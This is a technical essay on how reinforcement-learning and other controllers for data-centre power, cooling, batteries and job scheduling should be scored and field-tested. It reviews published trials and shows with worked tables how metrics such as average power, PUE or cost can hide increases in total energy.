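A power cap limits the power a processor or server may draw. Suppose a job keeps 1,000 kW of IT equipment busy for 10 hours, and a cap cuts the power by 20 per cent but makes the job run 30 per cent longer. Since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, the equipment uses 4 per cent more energy for the same job. In the table, cooling power falls with IT power, but another 100 kW of overhead stays fixed, so the longer run also adds overhead energy.

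| | Uncapped | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| IT power (kW) | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cooling power (kW) | 200 | 160 |
| Other overhead (kW) | 100 | 100 |
| Total power (kW) | 1,300 | 1,060 |
| Running time (hours) | 10 | 13 |
| IT energy for the job (kWh) | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| Site energy for the job (kWh) | 13,000 | 13,780 |

The cap lowers average site power by 18 per cent but raises the energy for the job by 6 per cent, so a controller scored on average power would choose the cap even though the job uses more energy.

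The result also depends on what the servers do after the uncapped job ends. If they start another job at once, the cap adds 780 kWh per job. If they sit idle for the remaining three hours and draw 300 kW, cooling and other overhead bring the site's total draw to 460 kW. The uncapped run then uses 14,380 kWh over the 13 hours, 600 kWh more than the capped run. A fair comparison covers the same period, including any idle time, and the same completed jobs.

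### Energy per completed job

Energy per completed job is a safer score than average power because a controller can't improve it just by working more slowly. Counting jobs is simple when they are alike but harder when they differ, because useful work is then difficult to define. The score also needs a deadline, because the speed that uses the least energy may be far too slow for the people waiting.

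Measurements by Raj, Perarnau and Gokhale (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Performance-aware Reduction in Power Consumption*, show why. They ran STREAM, a memory-bandwidth test, ten times on a server under each of three settings. The average power in the table is calculated from their times and energies.

| Processor cap | Time (s) | Processor energy (kJ) | Average power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
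| Highest | 245 | 60.97 | 249 |
| Set by the learned controller | 261 | 48.23 | 185 |
| Lowest | 501 | 47.49 | 95 |

The lowest cap gives the lowest average power by a wide margin and the lowest processor energy by 1.5 per cent, but it takes almost twice as long as the learned controller. A five-minute deadline would rule it out. Counting the whole server's energy would also rule it out, because the lowest cap saves only 740 joules of processor energy over the learned controller and runs for 240 seconds longer. The extra running time cancels that saving if the rest of the server draws more than about 3 watts.

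The program sends a signal each time it finishes its main loop, and the rate of these signals measures the job's progress. Raj and colleagues rejected negative power as a reward because it ignores progress. They chose progress divided by power, with an optional penalty on the cap. This ratio is the work done per joule, so it falls by about 4 per cent in the example of the 20 per cent power cut.

Adding this ratio up every second can still reward a controller for using more energy. A job of W loops that takes T seconds at power P earns W/(T × P) each second, or W/P over the whole run. Because T cancels out, a run at half the power and a third of the speed earns twice as much in total, although it uses 50 per cent more energy. Discounting limits the problem when the job lasts much longer than the controller looks ahead. A simpler remedy is to penalise the controller for the site energy used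 in each step, without discounting, and add a large penalty for a missed deadline. The energy penalties then add up to the energy used by the job.

### The 2026 offline controller

Raj, Perarnau and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency*, put more weight on speed. Their reward is progress cubed divided by processor power, with a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For a steady run, progress is W/T and energy E is P × T, so

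progress³ / P = W³ / (T³ × P) = W³ / (E × T²).

Maximising the reward therefore minimises energy multiplied by the square of the running time, a common measure in supercomputing. The cap that cuts power by 20 per cent and lengthens running time by 30 per cent would lower this reward by 43 per cent.

In the 2023 study, Raj and colleagues fitted a curve relating STREAM's progress to processor power, which shows the effect of the cube clearly. Progress is proportional to 1 − e^(−0.041(P − 24.3)), with P in watts, so each extra watt adds less speed. The table gives the power at which three scores peak on that curve, assuming the rest of the server draws 100 W.

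| Score | Best processor power | Share of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress / processor power | 52 W | 68% |
| Progress / (processor power + 100 W) | 76 W | 88% |
| Progress³ / processor power | 83 W | 91% |

Including the energy used by the rest of the server moves the best setting most of the way to the one the cube gives. This is also easier to justify than using the cube, because the memory and fans do use that energy, whereas the cube adds a preference for speed that could be specified directly as a deadline.

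The 2023 controller learned on a mathematical model of the server. The 2026 controller learned offline from recorded data, so it needed no separate model for each program. To collect the data, Raj and colleagues ran six benchmark programs under power caps chosen at random from 16 values between 78 and 165 watts. They recorded one reading a second, which gave 1,291 data points in about 22 minutes. Each point contained the program's progress, the power, three measures of how the processor was using its time and memory, the cap, the reward and the next reading.

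Training used conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support. The network is small, taking five inputs and outputting an estimate for each cap. Every second, the controller applies the cap with the highest estimate.

On twelve benchmarks, including six not used in training, the controller cut processor energy by an average of 20 per cent compared with uncapped running and lengthened the runs by 7.4 per cent. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows how much power everything other than the processor can draw, per watt of uncapped processor power, before the extra energy it uses during the longer run cancels the saving.

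| Benchmark | Processor energy saved | Extra time | Break-even power elsewhere (W per processor watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM Scale | 32.6% | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| STREAM Triad | 32.9% | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| NPB-EP | 5.9% | 1.5% | 4.0 |
| NPB-MG | 21.7% | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| NPB-BT | 8.3% | 6.4% | 1.3 |
| NPB-FT | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.7 |

The STREAM programs spend much of their time waiting for memory, so slowing the processor adds little to their run time. Their energy savings would probably remain if the whole system's energy were counted. NPB-FT's saving would disappear if the rest of the server and its share of the overhead drew more than about 120 watts, and the measured saving is only about as large as the variation between runs.

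The strongest alternative was a conventional feedback controller tuned separately for each program. It saved 8.5 per cent on average and lengthened runs by 6.3 per cent. On one benchmark, STREAM Add, it saved slightly more than the learned controller with a third of the slowdown. Another learned controller, rewarded only for instructions executed per clock cycle, saved 0.5 per cent and lengthened runs by 14 per cent. Instruction count is a poor measure of work because a processor can execute many instructions while it waits for data.

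The figures for a third competing method, a feedback controller with one tuning for all programs, look wrong. On NPB-EP, it reportedly used 124 per cent more energy and took 17 per cent longer than the uncapped run. Its average power would then be almost double, which a power cap can't cause. The study's main comparison, with uncapped running, doesn't depend on those figures. The study covers only one type of server, without graphics processors, and only programs that repeat a loop often enough to give a steady signal.

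### Buying electricity early

A battery changes when the site buys electricity but not how much computing the site does. Suppose the battery charges with 1,000 kWh bought at $0.05 per kWh, for $50. After losses, it returns 900 kWh, replacing electricity that would have cost $0.15 per kWh, or $135. The site's bill falls by $85, but its consumption rises by 100 kWh.

A controller that minimised energy would leave this battery unused, while one that minimised the energy bill would use it whenever the later price was at least 11 per cent above the earlier one, even if the battery wore out sooner. In this example, using the battery loses money if wear costs more than 9.4 cents per kWh delivered.

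Carbon emissions and peak demand can move in other directions. The next table is for a hypothetical site that draws a steady 1,300 kW, charges its battery over two hours and discharges it over another two. Electricity costs $0.10 per kWh outside those four hours. The grid emits 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh while the battery charges and 0.40 kg the rest of the day.

| One day | Without battery | With battery | Change |
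|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (kWh) | 31,200 | 31,300 | +100 |
| Energy bill | $3,120 | $3,035 | −$85 |
| Carbon dioxide (kg) | 12,610 | 12,700 | +90 |
| Peak demand (kW) | 1,300 | 1,800 | +500 |

Many large customers also pay for their highest demand each month. At $10 per kW, the extra 500 kW would cost $5,000 a month, almost twice the $2,550 saved by using the battery on 30 days. If the low price lasted eight hours, the controller could charge the battery at 125 kW and add only $1,250 to the monthly bill.

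Energy, cost, carbon and peak demand are separate aims, and a site may reasonably give up some of one for another. An operator might accept 100 kWh of losses to save $85 or to relieve a strained local grid. The specification should name the aim the controller optimises and set limits or weights for the others. The operator should report all four against the same baseline, each in its own unit, along with the work completed, the jobs that missed their deadlines and the energy left in storage. If the report gave only the cost, a reader might mistake the $85 for an energy saving.

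A battery that starts the period full and ends it empty creates a false saving, here 900 kWh, just as postponing cooling past the end of the period does. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks for reinforcement learning, deals with this by penalising the squared difference between the battery's final charge and a target.

### Cooling a room early

A room can store cooling in much the same way. The operator cools it below its usual temperature while electricity is cheap, then runs the chillers less when the price rises. The cooler room takes in more heat from outside, or loses less to it, so the chillers have more heat to remove in total. However, chillers work more efficiently in cool night air, so cooling the room at night can still reduce their total energy use.

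*Electricity Price-Aware Scheduling of Data Center Cooling* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a chiller removes 5 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity when the outside air is at 15 °C or below, and that this falls steadily to 2.5 kWh at 40 °C. The table uses these rates and the same prices as the battery example. The site removes 1,150 kWh of heat at night to avoid removing 1,000 kWh the next afternoon.

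| Outside temperature | Electricity without precooling (kWh) | Electricity with precooling (kWh) | Change in energy (kWh) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C at night, 30 °C in the afternoon | 286 | 256 | −30 | −$30 |
| 25 °C at both times | 250 | 288 | +38 | −$23 |

Precooling cuts the bill in both cases but saves energy only when the night is cooler. The table leaves out the effects of room temperature on the chiller and the server fans, so an operator has to measure the change in energy use on site.

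Khojaste and colleagues' controller sets how many of four chillers run each hour. It minimises the expected cost of cooling electricity plus penalties for temperatures outside 18 to 27 °C. In simulations of New England summers from 2011 to 2024, cooling consistently cost less with this controller than with either of two simple rules, one that held the room at 27 °C and one that stopped cooling at peak hours. The study reports cost savings but not total energy use.

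The savings also depend on how much heat the building can store. The simulated room is 3,000 square metres with a 4-metre ceiling, so its air absorbs only about 36 kWh as it warms from 18 to 27 °C. At their base load of 1 MW, the servers give off that much heat in about two minutes. The model also counts heat stored in the concrete floor and the equipment, and assumes both are always at air temperature. Real concrete warms and cools more slowly than air, so the servers' inlets could reach the temperature limit well before the floor had absorbed as much heat as the model assumes.

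Shifting work to cheaper hours can cut a site's electricity bill without cutting its energy use. A site that buys 1,000 kWh at $0.15 per kWh and 1,000 kWh at $0.05 pays $200. If it moves 500 kWh to the cheaper hours, it pays $150, which is 25 per cent less, for the same amount of electricity. News outlets disagree about whether the 25 per cent saving in a 2026 Penn State cooling study is in cost or energy, so the figure is not evidence of an energy saving unless the paper's kilowatt-hour totals confirm it.

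### Moving jobs to cleaner hours or other sites

Postponing a job can cut its emissions, but the job still has to run. The score should therefore count jobs left unfinished at the end of the period or include the energy they will need. If a job moves to another site, the score has to cover both sites. Otherwise, it will record the saving at the first site and miss the extra consumption at the second.

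Moving a job to a site with cleaner electricity may not reduce its emissions if that site has a higher PUE. Suppose a job needs 1,000 kWh of IT energy. At a site with a PUE of 1.1 and a grid that emits 0.50 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the job would produce 550 kg. At a site with a PUE of 1.3 and a grid that emits 0.45 kg per kWh, it would produce 585 kg. Differences in server efficiency can also change the result.

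A grid's carbon intensity can be given as an average or a marginal rate. The average rate is the grid's total emissions divided by its total output. The marginal rate is the extra emissions caused by one more unit of demand, and it depends on which power station supplies that unit. In the next example, grid A gets all its power from gas plants that emit 0.4 kg per kWh. Grid B gets 70 per cent from wind and nuclear plants, which are already producing all they can, and 30 per cent from coal plants, which emit 0.9 kg per kWh and can raise their output.

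| | Grid A | Grid B | Effect of moving 1,000 kWh from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.40 | 0.27 | −130 kg |
| Marginal intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.40 | 0.90 | +500 kg |

The move looks clean by average intensity, although it makes a gas plant burn less and a coal plant burn more. The marginal rate better reflects the immediate effect of a small decision like this one, but analysts have to estimate it because no meter shows which plant responded. The average is better suited to dividing a grid's emissions among all its customers. An operator who can obtain both should report both and say which one the controller used.

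### What joint controllers put in their rewards

In PowerZooJax's data-centre task, a single agent schedules jobs, cooling, a battery, a diesel generator and grid purchases every five minutes for a day. Its reward combines energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions. Pan and colleagues record power imbalance, overheating and unfinished work separately, so that failures remain visible even when the reward is high. In their example day, the agent charged the battery from the grid when prices were low, discharged it during the morning price peak, recharged it at midday and discharged it again in the evening, while serving the full computing load. This schedule follows the price closely, and every charge and discharge adds losses.

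In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers*, Lee, Prabawa and colleagues (2026) simulated three AI data centres on one local grid. One agent divides the jobs among the sites. An agent at each site can postpone training jobs by up to ten hours, assign graphics processors and set the supply-air temperature between 18 and 23 °C. The agents share one reward, which adds the computing completed and subtracts the electricity cost, carbon emissions and dropped jobs.

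The paper sets the weight on cost to 0.02 times the weight on carbon. If the program measures carbon in tonnes, as the paper's results do, this ratio is equivalent to a carbon price of $50 per tonne. If it uses kilograms, as the paper's carbon signal does, the equivalent price is $50,000 per tonne, and the electricity price hardly matters.

Lee and colleagues compared their preferred learning method with and without the carbon aim over a simulated day.

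| | Without carbon aim | With carbon aim |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | $2,555 | $2,085 |
| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 12.09 | 9.77 |
| Electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide (MWh) | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Average computing rate (paper's units) | 70.7 million | 65.7 million |
| Dropped jobs | 45 | 419 |
| Average PUE | 1.39 | 1.08 |

Emissions fell by 19 per cent, almost entirely because electricity use was lower, at about 16.5 MWh instead of 20.2 MWh by the paper's ratios. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by only about 1 per cent. The controller also did 7 per cent less computing, so the two columns are for different amounts of work.

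Most of the remaining difference seems to come from cooling. An objective that includes electricity cost already penalises a PUE of 1.39, even without a carbon aim, and the three other learning methods reached 1.14 to 1.18 without one. So the preferred method had probably learned a poor cooling policy in that run. With the other three methods, adding the carbon aim cut emissions by only 1 to 8 per cent, which is a more cautious estimate of its effect.

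Shifting work to other hours seems to have saved little money per kWh. Electricity cost about 12.6 cents per kWh under the controller with the carbon aim, while a constant load would have cost 12.2 cents at the study's prices. The paper does show training jobs moving from the expensive midday hours to the cheaper evening, but many of the other jobs had to finish within 15 or 30 minutes.

Lee and colleagues state that their carbon signal is an average intensity, adjusted for how power flows through the local network. Their 19 per cent cut is therefore in the emissions assigned to the data centres, and the change in power-station emissions could be larger or smaller. In their simulator and in PowerZooJax, as in LC-Opt, server power doesn't respond to temperature, so neither can be used to test whether a joint controller would find the supply-air temperature with the lowest total power.

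## Testing whether a controller lowered total energy

To find out whether a controller saves electricity overall, the operator has to run it on the real plant and compare it with the one it would replace. The comparison is difficult because the saving may be only 1 per cent of the site's power, while weather and computing load can change that power by several per cent from day to day.

### Before the controller takes over

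The operator should write down the outcome and the boundary before collecting any data. The main outcome is total site energy for a stated amount of useful work. The plan should also give the smallest saving worth finding, the length of the trial, the temperature and service limits, and the allowed reasons for excluding a day. Otherwise an analyst can try total energy, cooling energy, PUE and several subsets of the data, then report whichever looks best. If a controller changes nothing and the analyst tests five independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one shows a significant difference.

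Energy results have to include whether the controller stayed within its operating limits. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven control methods in a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two of the learned methods used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its 22 °C limit, so a comparison of energy use alone would have made them look good.

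The baseline should be a controller that a competent engineer has recently tuned. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, show how much of a saving can come from a poor baseline. They modelled the warm-water loop at Frontier, the supercomputer that LC-Opt also simulates. The loop's pumps ran at fixed settings of about 200 kilograms of water a second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer, and the loop carried 2.9 times the flow it needed to stay within its temperature limits. In the model, adjusting only the flow, with ordinary optimisation and no learning, cut the cooling system's energy use by 20.4 per cent. A learned controller tested against the fixed settings could show much the same saving, although a better rule would have achieved it too.

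Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane avoided some of this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. The existing rules were retuned before the trial, so the learned controller was compared with an improved version of them.

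Before the trial, the new controller should run in advice-only mode. It receives live readings and calculates settings, but the old controller keeps running the plant. Engineers can then look for advice that would break a limit, and check how the advice changes when a sensor fails.

Evaluators should check that the controller's model responds to the settings the controller adjusts. Luo and colleagues' historical data came from fixed rules that rarely changed some settings, so a neural network could predict energy use well while ignoring those settings. The team therefore wrote tests that changed one setting at a time, such as moving the chilled-water temperature 0.5 °F above and below 42 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected.

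Advice-only mode can't measure a saving, because the advice is never applied to the plant. Any saving calculated at this stage comes from the controller's own model.

### Taking turns on the same plant

In a switchback test, two controllers alternate running the same plant on a planned schedule. Luo and colleagues switched controllers daily for three months at each site, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, daily switching also means that each controller runs once on every day of the week over a fortnight. Frequent switching also limits the effect of meter drift.

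The weakness of this design is carry-over, where one controller's actions affect the other's results. Stored heat is the main cause. In an earlier example, letting 50 cubic metres of chilled water warm by 3 °C postponed 35 kWh of chiller electricity. Suppose the new controller runs this loop 3 °C warmer than the old one. The water warms during each of the new controller's turns, so the chiller uses 35 kWh less. During each of the old controller's turns, the chiller uses an extra 35 kWh to cool the water again. The new controller therefore appears to use 70 kWh less per turn than the old one, none of which is a real saving.

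| Length of each turn | Site energy per turn at 1,300 kW | False saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,300 kWh | 5.4% |
| 4 hours | 5,200 kWh | 1.3% |
| 24 hours | 31,200 kWh | 0.2% |

Hourly turns would produce a false saving of 5 per cent, when the operator is looking for an effect of 1 per cent. Longer turns reduce the error, and discarding the data just after each handover removes most of what is left. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours. At another site, the engineer should measure how long the water, air and rack temperatures take to settle after a few practice handovers, then discard that much data after each handover in the test.

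If the handover always happens at midnight, the trial will have no usable data from the first hours of the morning, when outside air is often coolest and economisers provide the most cooling. Moving the handover to a different hour every fortnight fills that gap. A controller that cools the plant at night to save power in the afternoon needs to run for several days at a time, because a badly timed handover would let the other controller use the cooling it had stored.

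Unfinished computing can carry over as well. If warm servers slow down under the new controller, some of their jobs will run the next day and add to the old controller's energy use. The operator should record the work completed in each turn and the backlog at each handover.

A controller that keeps learning changes during the trial. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, and its measured saving grew over time. They suggest possible reasons: more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Their result is therefore an average over a series of policies. An operator who wants to approve a particular policy should freeze it before the trial starts.

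### Adjusting for weather and load

Outdoor temperature and building load will not match exactly on alternating days. Luo and colleagues grouped hours with similar temperature and load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the hours the plant spent in it. A regression on temperature and load also adjusts for these mismatches.

The choice of load measure can change the result of a data-centre test. Adjusting for load must not remove a change that the controller caused, and a load-adjusted reward carries the same risk. For example, a new controller might warm the servers, so that IT power rises by 2 per cent for the same work while cooling power falls by 15 kW.

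| | Old controller, 100 jobs an hour | New controller, 100 jobs an hour | Old controller, 102 jobs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (kW) | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Cooling (kW) | 200 | 185 | 204 |
| Other overhead (kW) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total (kW) | 1,300 | 1,305 | 1,324 |

For the same work, the new controller uses 5 kW more than the old one. An analyst who matched hours by IT power would compare the new controller with the old one's busier hours and find a saving of 19 kW. Matching by jobs completed gives the right answer if the controller doesn't affect how many jobs the servers complete. If it does, the analyst should match by jobs received and report any difference in the work completed.

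### How many days the test needs

The length of the trial depends on how large a saving the operator wants to detect and how much energy use varies from day to day after adjustment. The usual significance level is 5 per cent, which means that the test will wrongly find a difference 5 per cent of the time if the controllers are equally good. The usual power is 80 per cent, which means that the test will detect a real saving of the specified size 80 per cent of the time.

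If days are independent, the number needed for each controller is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of daily energy and δ is the saving to be detected, both as percentages of the average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the saving to be detected makes the trial four times as long.

| Outcome | Saving to detect | Daily variation | Days per controller |
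|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy, unadjusted | 1% | 8% | 1,005 |
| Total energy, adjusted | 1% | 2% | 63 |
| Total energy, adjusted | 2% | 2% | 16 |
| Total energy, adjusted more precisely | 1% | 1% | 16 |
| Cooling energy | 10% | 5% | 4 |

The variation figures are illustrative, and the real ones would come from an operator's past data. With 2 per cent variation, a trial of total energy takes 126 days, or nine fortnights of alternating controllers. A trial of cooling energy could finish in eight days, four per controller. The formula slightly underestimates the length of such a short trial, because four days of data give only a rough estimate of the variation. A standard t-test allows for this and needs six days per controller, or 12 in total.

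At the 1,300 kW site, a 10 per cent cut in cooling power saves 20 kW, or 1.5 per cent of the total. An engineer can detect that saving on the cooling meter after about four days per controller, but needs 27 days on the site meter. Much of the appeal of narrow metrics is that the test is shorter and cheaper and the result is clearer. However, the cooling meter can't show whether the servers used an extra 20 kW, cancelling the saving.

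Days are rarely independent, because a hot spell or a large computing job can last for a week. If each controller runs in one long block, one of them may get the whole hot spell, which distorts the comparison. If the controllers alternate daily, the correlation between neighbouring days makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, comparing each day with its neighbour halves the variance of the difference, so about 32 pairs of days are enough instead of 63.

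The analyst should calculate the uncertainty from whole days instead of five-minute readings. A day contains 288 readings, but each mostly repeats information from the one before, so treating them as independent would make the margin of error about 17 times too small. With 63 days per controller and 2 per cent variation between days, the 95 per cent margin is about 0.7 percentage points. A measured saving of 1.0 per cent would then mean the true saving is probably between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent. If the measured saving were 0.4 per cent, the operator could not rule out a small increase in energy use.

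A set of reference servers can shorten the trial. The operator picks some machines of each model, gives them the same constant computing load throughout and meters their power. If their average daily power varies by 0.3 per cent, six days per controller are enough to detect a change of 0.5 per cent. The operator can then scale that change up to the whole hall and subtract it from the cooling saving. The estimate depends on the reference servers being typical in model, position and workload, so it is better as an early warning than as a replacement for the site total.

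### Comparing energy before and after installation

Many energy-saving projects can't alternate between old and new equipment. For these, the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol and ASHRAE's Guideline 14 describe a baseline-model method. An analyst fits a formula for energy use to data from before the change, typically with weather and activity as inputs. After the change, the formula predicts what the site would have used without it, and the saving is the prediction minus the meter reading.

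The method doesn't require the operator to keep switching controllers, and it can cover a full year of weather. It can also include slow effects that daily alternation would hide, such as a coil that gets dirtier when the new controller runs it harder.

The main problem with a before-and-after comparison is that other things change too. If an operator replaces 5 per cent of the IT load with servers that draw 20 per cent less power, IT power falls by 1 per cent, or 10 kW at a site with a 1 MW IT load. Unless the analyst corrects for the new servers, the comparison attributes those 10 kW to the controller. In a switchback test, both controllers would have run with the new servers.

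Bias in the baseline model also matters, because collecting more days of data does not remove it. Jadhav and Liu checked their Frontier model against Guideline 14 and report a bias within 2.5 per cent, which is good for a simulation of a large plant. At a 1,300 kW site, a model of total power with that bias could be wrong by 32 kW, more than twice the 13 kW that a 1 per cent saving would represent.

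If a controller is only software, switching back takes minutes, so a switchback test is usually the better choice. The international protocol also allows such on/off tests. An operator can run a switchback test for a few months to estimate the saving, then use a baseline model to check whether it lasts through the year.

### How operators have tested real controllers

Few learned controllers have reached this stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 63 papers, 28 of which proposed a way to control cooling or computing. Of those 28, 18 used only simulation or replayed data, two used a test facility or field deployment, and three reported results from a production data centre. The review also found that papers often leave the baseline unspecified and rarely state the boundary. The exact shares are uncertain because one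 person classified the papers from their abstracts and the search covered only about 194 papers. Ullah and colleagues put the simulation-only share between 46 and 82 per cent.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced what is still the best-known live result. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) described a different system on the server floor of a large data centre. The table compares these two with the later trials.

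| Trial | Design and baseline | Duration | Energy counted | Reported saving | Was server power measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Learned advice switched on and off at one site | Not stated; one typical day shown | Cooling energy and PUE | 40% of cooling energy, 15% of PUE overhead | Yes, as part of PUE, but no figures given |
| Lazic and colleagues | About a day of learned control against a week of the existing local controllers | Just over a week | Fan power and water used by room air units, as a cost | 6% and 9% for two versions | Yes, but treated as an outside influence |
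| Luo and colleagues | Daily alternation with retuned rules in two commercial buildings | 3 months each | Chiller plant | 9% and 13% | Not a data-centre trial |
| Meta | Learned airflow setpoint against the old rule's setpoint in one region | Pilot since 2021 | Supply fans, and water separately | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Used as an input; no change reported |
| Zhan and colleagues | Selected periods against the existing local controllers in two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | Room air units | 14–21% | Yes, but not related to work completed |

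None of these trials reports total site energy for a fixed amount of work.

#### Google's 40 per cent

Google's 2016 system used neural networks to predict future PUE and recommended the settings with the lowest predicted value. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would not breach a limit. On the day that Evans and Gao show, PUE dropped when the recommendations were turned on and rose when they were turned off. This is good evidence that the system lowered PUE, but not that it lowered total energy. Evans and Gao give no margin of error and no total in kilowatt-hours.

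Critics mostly object to how little this result reveals. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 40 per cent figure as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator can expect. Jadhav and Liu write that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but the paper by Lazic and colleagues contains no such criticism and credits DeepMind with showing that machine learning can improve PUE.

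There is also some doubt about what kind of controller Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The 2016 description fits predictive control better. However, Luo and colleagues describe the algorithm in their reinforcement-learning trial as similar to the one that later ran Google's cooling directly. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent from that later system after a few months.

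Data Centre Magazine (2026) overstates the claim in two ways. It applies the 40 per cent to Google's global fleet, although the 2016 test took place at one data centre, and it reports the 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead as a 15 per cent improvement in PUE. The second figure can't be right, because Google gives its fleet's average PUE in 2025 as 1.09, and a 15 per cent cut would bring that to 0.93, below the lowest value a site can reach without credit for reused heat.

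#### One day against one week

Lazic and colleagues' controller learned a linear model of the server floor from three hours of cautious random changes to fans and valves, then planned new settings every 30 seconds. To compare this controller with the existing ones, the team kept only the readings in which temperature and pressure were close to target, about 74 per cent of the data, and grouped them by server load and the temperature of the incoming chilled water.

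The learned controller's cost index was 12 per cent higher than that of the existing controllers in the group with cool water and light load, but 31 per cent lower in the group with warmer water and heavy load. It ran for one day, so the experiment could not show how much the result would vary from day to day. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that precise figures would need longer experiments.

The index was 17.9 per cent lower overall, which Jadhav and Liu cite as a cost reduction. But the index is the score the controller minimised. It squares each fan and valve setting, and Lazic and colleagues state that it doesn't correspond exactly to money. They estimate an actual cost saving of 6 per cent for the version with the same temperature target as the existing controllers, and about 9 per cent for a version that controlled cold-aisle temperature directly.

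Because the analysis grouped readings by server power, it could have missed a small rise in the power used by the servers' own fans. Lazic and colleagues explain that the pressure difference between the aisles affects how hard these fans have to work, and the two sets of controllers held slightly different pressures.

#### The two-building trial

Luo and colleagues' trial has the strongest design of the five. It alternated controllers daily, discarded the hours after each handover, adjusted for weather and load, and used an improved baseline. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the 9 per cent saving was on the university campus and the 13 per cent in the mixed-use building.

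The headline figures have no margins of error, but a rough calculation suggests that chance can't explain them. Alternating the controllers for three months gives about 45 days of data for each. Even if daily energy still varied by 10 per cent after adjustment, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

The trial also shows why a wide boundary helps. The learned controller sometimes made the towers produce colder water than the old rules did, which used more tower power but saved more in the chillers. A reward based on tower power alone would have discouraged this. However, the boundary left out the fans that blow air through the building, which may need more power if the chilled water is warmer.

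The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was already running near its limits. Both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so the average saving over a full year might differ. The percentages are even less likely to hold for a data centre, because its load is steadier and its servers react to air temperature.

#### Meta's airflow and Zhan's server rooms

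Meta compares the learned airflow setpoint with the one its old rule would have chosen, and notes that the reduction in airflow is easily converted into a fan energy saving. The 20 per cent saving may therefore be partly calculated. By the cube law, cutting airflow by only 7 per cent cuts fan energy by about 20 per cent. Temperatures stayed within Meta's limits, but Meta does not say in its account whether the server fans sped up as the supply fans slowed.

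Zhan and colleagues publish enough data for a reader to check more. Their controller adjusted the fans and water valves of up to 11 air units in each of two rooms at a commercial data centre in China. They scored it by dividing the air units' energy use by the servers' energy use. Like PUE, this ratio improves when the servers draw more power.

The comparison periods are also uneven. The existing controllers' figures come from 5 and 6 May. Tests with four air units under learned control on 7 to 9 May showed savings of 14 to 18 per cent, and a run with six units in late September showed 16 per cent in both rooms. The largest savings, 20 and 21 per cent, come from runs with all the air units in October and November, compared with the same two days in May. A separate pair of two-week runs in June and July is more convincing because the periods were longer and next to each other. In those runs,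 the learned controller had the better ratio at every level of server load.

Adding server power to the air units' power shows how hard it is to find the effect in the total.

| Room A | Servers (kW) | Air units (kW) | Sum (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controllers, 5–6 May | 553.7 | 24.2 | 577.9 |
| Learned control of four units, 7–9 May | 549.4 | 20.0 | 569.4 |
| Learned control of six units, 23–29 September | 572.8 | 20.8 | 593.6 |
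| Learned control of all units, 11–12 November | 577.6 | 19.7 | 597.3 |

The air units used about 4 kW less in every case, but the sum was 8 kW lower in May and 16 to 19 kW higher in the autumn. Changes in computing workload probably explain most of this, but no one can separate them from any effect of the controller without a count of the work done. In the other room, server power differed by 15 kW between the two days when only the existing controllers were running.

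There is some reason to think the servers did not cancel the saving. Server fans speed up in warmer air, but in one comparison the cold aisle was slightly cooler under the learned controller. The controller slowed the room fans and opened the water valves a little further, which could have moved some of the load to the chilled-water plant. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps' speed or the water temperature, but they did not report the chillers' power.

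### From a cooling saving to a site saving

The percentage saving for a site is the percentage saving in cooling energy multiplied by cooling's share of total energy. If cooling uses 200 kW and IT equipment uses 1,000 kW of a site's 1,300 kW, cooling's share is 15.4 per cent, so a 10 per cent cut in cooling power saves 20 kW, or 1.5 per cent of the total. A 2 per cent increase in IT power would add 20 kW and cancel that saving. In practice, a slightly smaller increase would cancel it, because the cooling plant also uses power to remove the extra heat.

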